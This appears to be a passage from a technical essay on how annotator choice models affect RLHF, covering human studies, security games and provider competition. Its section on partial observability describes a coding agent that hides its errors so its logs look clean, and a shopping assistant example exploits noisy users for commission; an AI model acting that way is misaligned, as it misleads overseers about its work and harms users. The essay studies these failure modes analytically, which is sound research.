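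In a simulation, the agent had to reach a goal on a 7-by-7 grid without entering two cliff squares, and some of its moves were random. The simulated annotator assumed a share of random moves that could differ from the true share. These are the average returns after training, where higher is better:

| True share of random moves | Annotator assumes none | Annotator assumes the true share | Annotator assumes 50% |
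|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 | 3.47 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 | −0.32 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 | −4.14 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 | −7.36 |

Assuming the true share of random moves gave the best result in three of the four cases. In this grid, expecting too little of an agent was worse than expecting too much, although Dandekar and colleagues emphasize the danger of expecting too much. Assuming that a perfect agent made half its moves at random lowered the result by 4.45 points, while assuming that a half-random agent was perfect lowered it by 1.09.

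In the human study, people compared 15 pairs of simulated driving videos. Both cars in a pair drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. After filtering, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious car more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). If we drew one person at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the one who saw the crash was more cautious would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other was.

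Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video, and the analysis used only answers participants gave with extreme confidence. The crash group also described the car's abilities less favorably, which suggests the video changed their beliefs. Still, watching a crash might make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of the car.

### Changing the annotators to fit the model

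So far the remedy has been to find a model that describes people better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested the reverse, influencing people to follow the model that the algorithm assumes. It used a similar delivery game and three kinds of intervention. Some participants saw each segment's partial return or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these quantities and practiced choosing by it. For a further group, only the question changed. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", it asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" (for partial return) or reflected "better decision-making" (for regret).

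The table shows the share of picks that agreed with the intended model, first without the intervention and then with it:

| Intervention | Toward partial return | Toward regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

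The changes in the first two rows were significant in both directions, but only the changes toward partial return were significant in the last two. Without any intervention, people's picks agreed with regret more often than with partial return in every row, which supports the 2022 finding and left less room to increase agreement with regret. Participants who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate when they moved to a new game. In a version with random teleportation, asking about decision-making lowered agreement with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, though not significantly. Apart from the first row, each group had only nine or ten people, so a few individuals could have had a large effect on the results.

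Closer agreement with the preference model usually led to better learned rewards, but people trained to judge by partial return were an exception. They followed the rule well, yet the rewards learned from their choices often led to poor policies. The segments came from random moves, and few pairs contained one that ended early, so the data held little information about the overall level of the reward. Training people to fit a model doesn't help if the model discards information the optimizer needs.

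One objection is that this changes people to suit the method, when the point of collecting preferences is to find out what people want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how a person turns their reward function into choices, not the reward function itself. The experiments partly support them. Participants had learned a fixed set of rewards, the researchers judged the resulting policies by those rewards, and most interventions improved the policies. No question is neutral, either. If one annotator takes "prefer" to mean the better outcome and another takes it to mean the better decision, a clearer question removes the misunderstanding without changing what either of them values.

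This defense is weaker outside a game. Real annotators bring their own values, so nobody can check whether training has changed them. Participants' opinions also suggest that the choice of rule matters. On a seven-point scale from always disagreeing to always agreeing, those trained on regret rated their agreement with the rule at 6.3 on average, compared with 4.2 for those trained on partial return. The second group often gave answers it didn't fully endorse so that the algorithm could be simpler. Telling annotators which question to answer seems reasonable when they accept the question as fair. If they often disagree with the answers it requires, their disagreement is evidence about what they want, and training them to ignore it removes that evidence from the data.

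## When annotators respond to the optimized policy

The argument for sharpening also assumes that annotators keep using the same choice rule when the policy changes. But people judge whatever the new policy writes, and developers often use those judgments for further training. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the policy) commits to a strategy and a follower (the annotator) observes it and then chooses. If the follower makes mistakes, the leader's best strategy may depend on those mistakes, even if β never changes.

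### A policy that moves first

Suppose a developer trains a shopping assistant to earn commission. It earns 1 when the user buys a suitable product and 3 when the user buys an unsuitable one. The user gains 1 from a suitable product and loses 1 on an unsuitable one. The assistant's payoff comes first:

| | User buys | User declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Suitable product** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Unsuitable product** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

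The user knows from reviews that a share $m$ of the recommendations are unsuitable, but can't tell which ones. Buying is then worth $1-2m$ to the user on average, and each sale earns the assistant $1+2m$. A perfect user buys as long as $m$ is below one half. The usual solution sets $m$ at one half, where buying and declining are equally good for the user, and assumes the user breaks the tie by buying. The assistant then earns 2 on average.

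A user who follows the logit rule buys with probability $\sigma(\beta(1-2m))$. At $m = 0.5$ this is 50% however large β is, so the assistant earns 1 instead of 2. The best plan against a user with β = 5 is to recommend unsuitable products only about 30% of the time. If β is 0.5, the best plan is to recommend nothing else. The next table shows what each plan earns if the developer is wrong about β:

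| Share of unsuitable products | True β = 0.5 | True β = 5 | Perfect user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (best for β = 0.5) | 1.13 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 30% (best for β = 5) | 0.88 | 1.41 | 1.60 |
| 50% (best for a perfect user) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The assistant loses 29% of the payoff it could get if it treats a user with β = 5 as perfect, and nearly all of it if it treats the same user as very noisy. Assuming too low a β is the safer error when inferring rewards, but it is the worse error in this game because the assistant's plan then depends on mistakes that the user hardly ever makes.

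The user's own gain does not rise steadily with β. When the assistant's plan is designed for the user it faces, a user with β = 5 gains 0.35 on average, a perfect user gains nothing, and a user with β = 0.5 loses 0.38. A little noise helps the user because the assistant has to make buying clearly worthwhile, but the assistant can profit from a lot of noise at the user's expense. This conflict exists only because the assistant and the user have different goals. If the assistant's reward were the user's own gain, recommending only suitable products would be best at every β.

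### Security games

Researchers have studied this kind of planning most thoroughly for guards and attackers. In a security game, a defender decides how likely each target is to be guarded, and an attacker who knows these probabilities picks one target. Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, deliberately use two models of choice. The defender plans with a computer, so they assume that it optimizes, while the attacker is human and follows the logit rule. If $x_i$ is the probability that target $i$ is guarded, and $U_i^a$ and $U_i^d$ are the attacker's and defender's expected payoffs from an attack there, the defender's problem is

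$$\max_x \; \frac{\sum_i e^{\beta U_i^a(x_i)}\, U_i^d(x_i)}{\sum_i e^{\beta U_i^a(x_i)}} \qquad \text{subject to } \sum_i x_i \le M,\quad 0 \le x_i \le 1,$$

where $M$ is the number of guards. This ratio can have many local peaks, so an ordinary solver may stop at the wrong one. Their algorithm GOSAQ instead picks a value, checks whether any plan can reach it, and halves the range of possible values each time. If an attacker gains $R_i$ at an unguarded target and gets $P_i$ at a guarded one, substituting $y_i = e^{-\beta(R_i-P_i)x_i}$ makes each check a convex problem, which has no false peaks. GOSAQ can then get as close to the best plan as desired.

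It loses this guarantee when guard assignments are restricted, such as by a rule that an air marshal's flights must connect. A second algorithm, PASAQ, handles these restrictions by replacing the curves with straight segments. The US Coast Guard planned patrols in the port of Boston with a system that used PASAQ, described in *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013).

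*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) tested such plans on people recruited online. Players saw eight gates, with the payoffs and the chance that each was guarded, and chose one to attack. At least 80 people played each version. Plans designed for a logit attacker did significantly better than the plan designed for a perfect attacker in six of seven sets of payoffs. About two thirds of the time, players chose a different gate from the one a perfect attacker would have picked.

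The exact β mattered little. An estimate of 0.76 from earlier data and a new estimate of 0.55 led to plans that performed about equally well. Players' systematic attraction to the least guarded gate, beyond what its expected payoff justified, mattered more. Yang and colleagues added this attraction to the model and tested it on four further sets of payoffs. The change significantly improved the defender's results in the two sets where the defender lost heavily from a successful attack on that gate.

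A defender can also plan without modeling the attacker's mistakes. In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues (2012) present MATCH, a method that limits how much the defender can lose from any mistake. If the attacker gives up one point by choosing a worse target, the defender loses at most one point compared with what the defender would get if the attacker chose the best target. Across 104 sets of payoffs and 363 players, MATCH did at least as well as planning for a logit attacker in over 90% of cases.

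That result may reflect the assumed utility rather than the logit rule, so it isn't necessarily a reason to give up on behavioral models. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) kept the rule but replaced expected payoff with a weighted sum of the chance of being caught, the reward and the penalty. A statistical test found the new model compatible with players' choices in 51% of 100 payoff sets, compared with 8% for the old one. In new games, plans based on the new model beat MATCH significantly in 13 of 22 payoff sets and lost in one. When MATCH used the same utility and a tuned limit on losses, that advantage shrank to five wins against three losses. A good behavioral model and a robust plan can therefore be combined, and much of the benefit comes from knowing what people respond to. This is harder to learn in RLHF because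 the developer doesn't see the annotators' payoffs.

Ties like the one in the shopping example also occur in larger games. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed et al., 2026) simulates attacks on computer networks that contain decoys. A defender who plans for a perfect attacker often makes several targets equally attractive and counts on the attacker choosing the one best for the defender. A logit attacker chooses each of these targets with equal probability, so the defender gets the average of their payoffs. In one 16-node network, the defender expected −76.92 and got about −77.4. In another version with different severity scores, it expected −63.1 and got about −80.

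Planning for a logit attacker did better in all 144 combinations of network, assumed β and true β, with values from 0.5 to 50. In the first network the advantage was at most 0.49 points, and in a related test the plan did slightly worse against attackers who concentrated on a single best target. So assuming the wrong β can do much less harm than assuming no mistakes, although this isn't guaranteed, as the shopping example shows. These attackers were simulated, and each made only one move. Rahman and colleagues cite a proof by Černý and colleagues that finding the best plan against a logit opponent is NP-hard in games with several moves, which suggests that planning over a whole conversation would be difficult.

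### Annotators who see only part of what happened

An annotator may reason well and still reward bad behavior if the policy affects what they see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze this in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Let $s$ be everything that happened, $O(s)$ the part that the annotator sees, and $G(s)$ the true total reward. The annotator has a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ about what really happened and judges the behavior by its expected reward:

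$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

The annotator then compares these expected rewards using the logit rule. An engineer who assumes the annotator saw everything will fit $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, even with unlimited data. The engineer then optimizes the policy for how good its behavior appears.

For example, suppose a coding agent's task either succeeds, which is worth 1, or fails, which is worth −1. The annotator sees only a log. An agent that prints its errors succeeds 70% of the time. If it suppresses them, it misses some problems and succeeds only 60% of the time, but its log is always clean. The annotator thinks a clean log means success with 90% probability, so a clean log appears to be worth 0.8:

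| Agent | True reward | Apparent reward | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints errors | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Suppresses errors | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

Optimization favors the worse agent. Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the policy with the highest apparent reward has a lower true reward than the best policy, it must make annotators overestimate its behavior more, underestimate it less, or both. The proof is short. For any policy,

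$$\text{apparent reward} - \text{true reward} = \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}.$$

Moving from the best policy to the one that looks best can't lower the apparent reward, and it lowers the true reward. The left side therefore rises, and the right side must rise with it, through more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation, whether or not the system intends to deceive anyone. Reducing underestimation is harmless in itself, but a policy can put too much effort into it, for instance by documenting routine checks instead of doing useful work. They call this overjustification.

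More suspicious annotators wouldn't solve the problem in the example. If a clean log appears to be worth $v$, suppressing errors earns $v$ and printing them earns $0.7v - 0.3$. Suppression therefore looks better whenever $v > -1$, which holds unless the annotator is certain that a clean log means failure.

Modeling what the annotator sees can help, because an engineer who knows the annotator's beliefs can look for the true rewards that would produce the observed choices. In the example, the apparent gap between a clean log and one with errors is 1.8. If hidden and visible failures are equally bad, the annotator's choices reflect only 90% of the true gap between success and failure, so the true gap is 1.8/0.9, or 2. The training program can then penalize hidden failures if it can detect them.

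The choices don't determine the reward unless we assume that both kinds of failure are equally bad. An annotator who thinks hidden failures are harmless could judge clean logs the same way as one who thinks success is less valuable. Lang and colleagues show that some ambiguity can remain even with a perfect model of the annotator's beliefs. It disappears only if any two possible reward functions that would lead to different behavior also produce different apparent rewards. Real beliefs would be hard to measure, and they might change once annotators learned that the agent hides errors.

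### Competition between AI providers

Competition might make it harder for a provider to mislead its users, even when it has an incentive to. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who consults several AI systems before choosing an action. The systems have relevant information the user lacks, and each provider has its own goals. For example, a doctor might consult medical systems whose makers all want patients to recover but also want to sell their own drugs. No single system fully shares the doctor's goals, but if every drug company has a system, the commercial biases can cancel out on average.

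Some weighted average of the providers' utilities, plus a constant, must lie within $\varepsilon$ of the user's utility for every action and every state of the world. All utilities lie between 0 and 1. The providers first commit to how their systems will converse. The user then talks to all the systems, honestly reports how good each action currently seems, and chooses among $n$ actions by the logit rule.

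Suppose an honest conversation with any one provider would let the user estimate the value of every action to within $\eta$. Then in every equilibrium between the providers, the user's average utility is at least

$$U_{\text{full}} - 2\varepsilon - \big(2\eta + e^{4\beta\eta} - 1\big) - \frac{\ln n}{\beta},$$

where $U_{\text{full}}$ is what a perfect chooser with everyone's information would get. The last term covers the user's random mistakes and shrinks as β rises. The term in parentheses covers errors in the user's estimates and grows with β. With four actions, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the bound allows these losses:

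| β | Random mistakes | Estimation errors | Total, including 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

A high β can weaken the guarantee because the proof relies on the user behaving in almost the same way whichever provider switches to honest conversation. The user would normally do so, because they would learn almost the same thing in each case. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching, so the weighted average of their utilities can't rise by much. This average is close to the user's utility, so the user must already be doing nearly as well as they would with an honest provider. But a user with a very high β may choose differently because of a tiny difference in their estimates, and the comparison between providers then fails.

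This is a worst-case bound, so it doesn't mean that more careful users do worse. Collina and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational, strategic user loses at most $2\varepsilon$ if an honest provider could teach them exactly which action is best. The logit rule allows for providers who can teach this only approximately. A user could adopt the rule deliberately to get this guarantee, much as a little noise protected the shopping assistant's user.

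The guarantee has limited practical use because the general proof needs about $10^{27}$ rounds of conversation to ensure an accuracy of 0.001 with 99% probability. The proof also assumes that the user's and the providers' information overlaps enough that knowing either makes the other less useful. Real conversations may need far fewer rounds, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The experiments give some support to the assumption that providers' biases cancel out. Collina and colleagues prompted language models in 100 ways and compared their scores with average human ratings of films and with a simulated person's moral judgments. The best weighted average had a squared error about 71% lower than the best single model on films and about 52% lower on moral judgments. But a simple average did worse than the best single model on films, and the theorem limits the largest error rather than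 the average one. They also simulated competition, but only with users who pick a single provider, so they didn't test the result for logit users.

### Later rounds of feedback

A developer who collects new comparisons after each round of training will often show annotators two good responses instead of a good one and a bad one. Annotators will then disagree more even if β hasn't changed. With β = 1, a reward gap of 1 gives the better response 73% of the votes, and a gap of 0.1 gives it 52.5%. For a 95% chance that the majority picks the better response, the first gap requires about 10 votes and the second about 1,100. With only 100 votes at the smaller gap, the majority would pick the worse response about 27% of the time, and a policy with a small τ could turn that mistake into a strong preference.

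β itself may also change. Annotators might get better with practice, or worse because later responses are longer and their faults harder to find. Suppose β falls from 1 to 0.5 between rounds. An engineer who assumes that it stayed at 1 will infer only half of each later reward gap. A reward model trained on both rounds could then give up a real improvement from the second round to gain a smaller one from the first.

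The security experiments offer some evidence that the choice rule depends on the task and the people. Nguyen and colleagues estimated a β of 0.77 for online workers and 0.91 for intelligence experts playing the same games. When they increased the number of gates from 8 to 24, the fitted weight on the chance of being caught grew by a factor of about 1.6, the weight on rewards by 1.4 and the weight on penalties by 2.3. A change in β alone would have multiplied all three by the same number. Some of the difference may be estimation error, since the original weights came from only 33 people, but refitting the model improved the defender's results. The defender's plan beat MATCH significantly in 8 of 22 payoff sets and lost in 3 with the old weights, compared with 11 wins and 1 loss with the new ones. The experiments compared different tasks rather than successive rounds of feedback, so they don't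 show how annotators' consistency changes during RLHF.

Developers could measure such changes by repeating some old pairs in every round. If annotators agree as often as before on those pairs but less often on new ones, smaller reward gaps are a plausible explanation. But the old pairs can't show whether the new policy's faults have become harder to notice. To test that, developers could plant errors in responses written in the new policy's style and measure how often annotators notice them. This would work only for kinds of error that developers already know how to plant.
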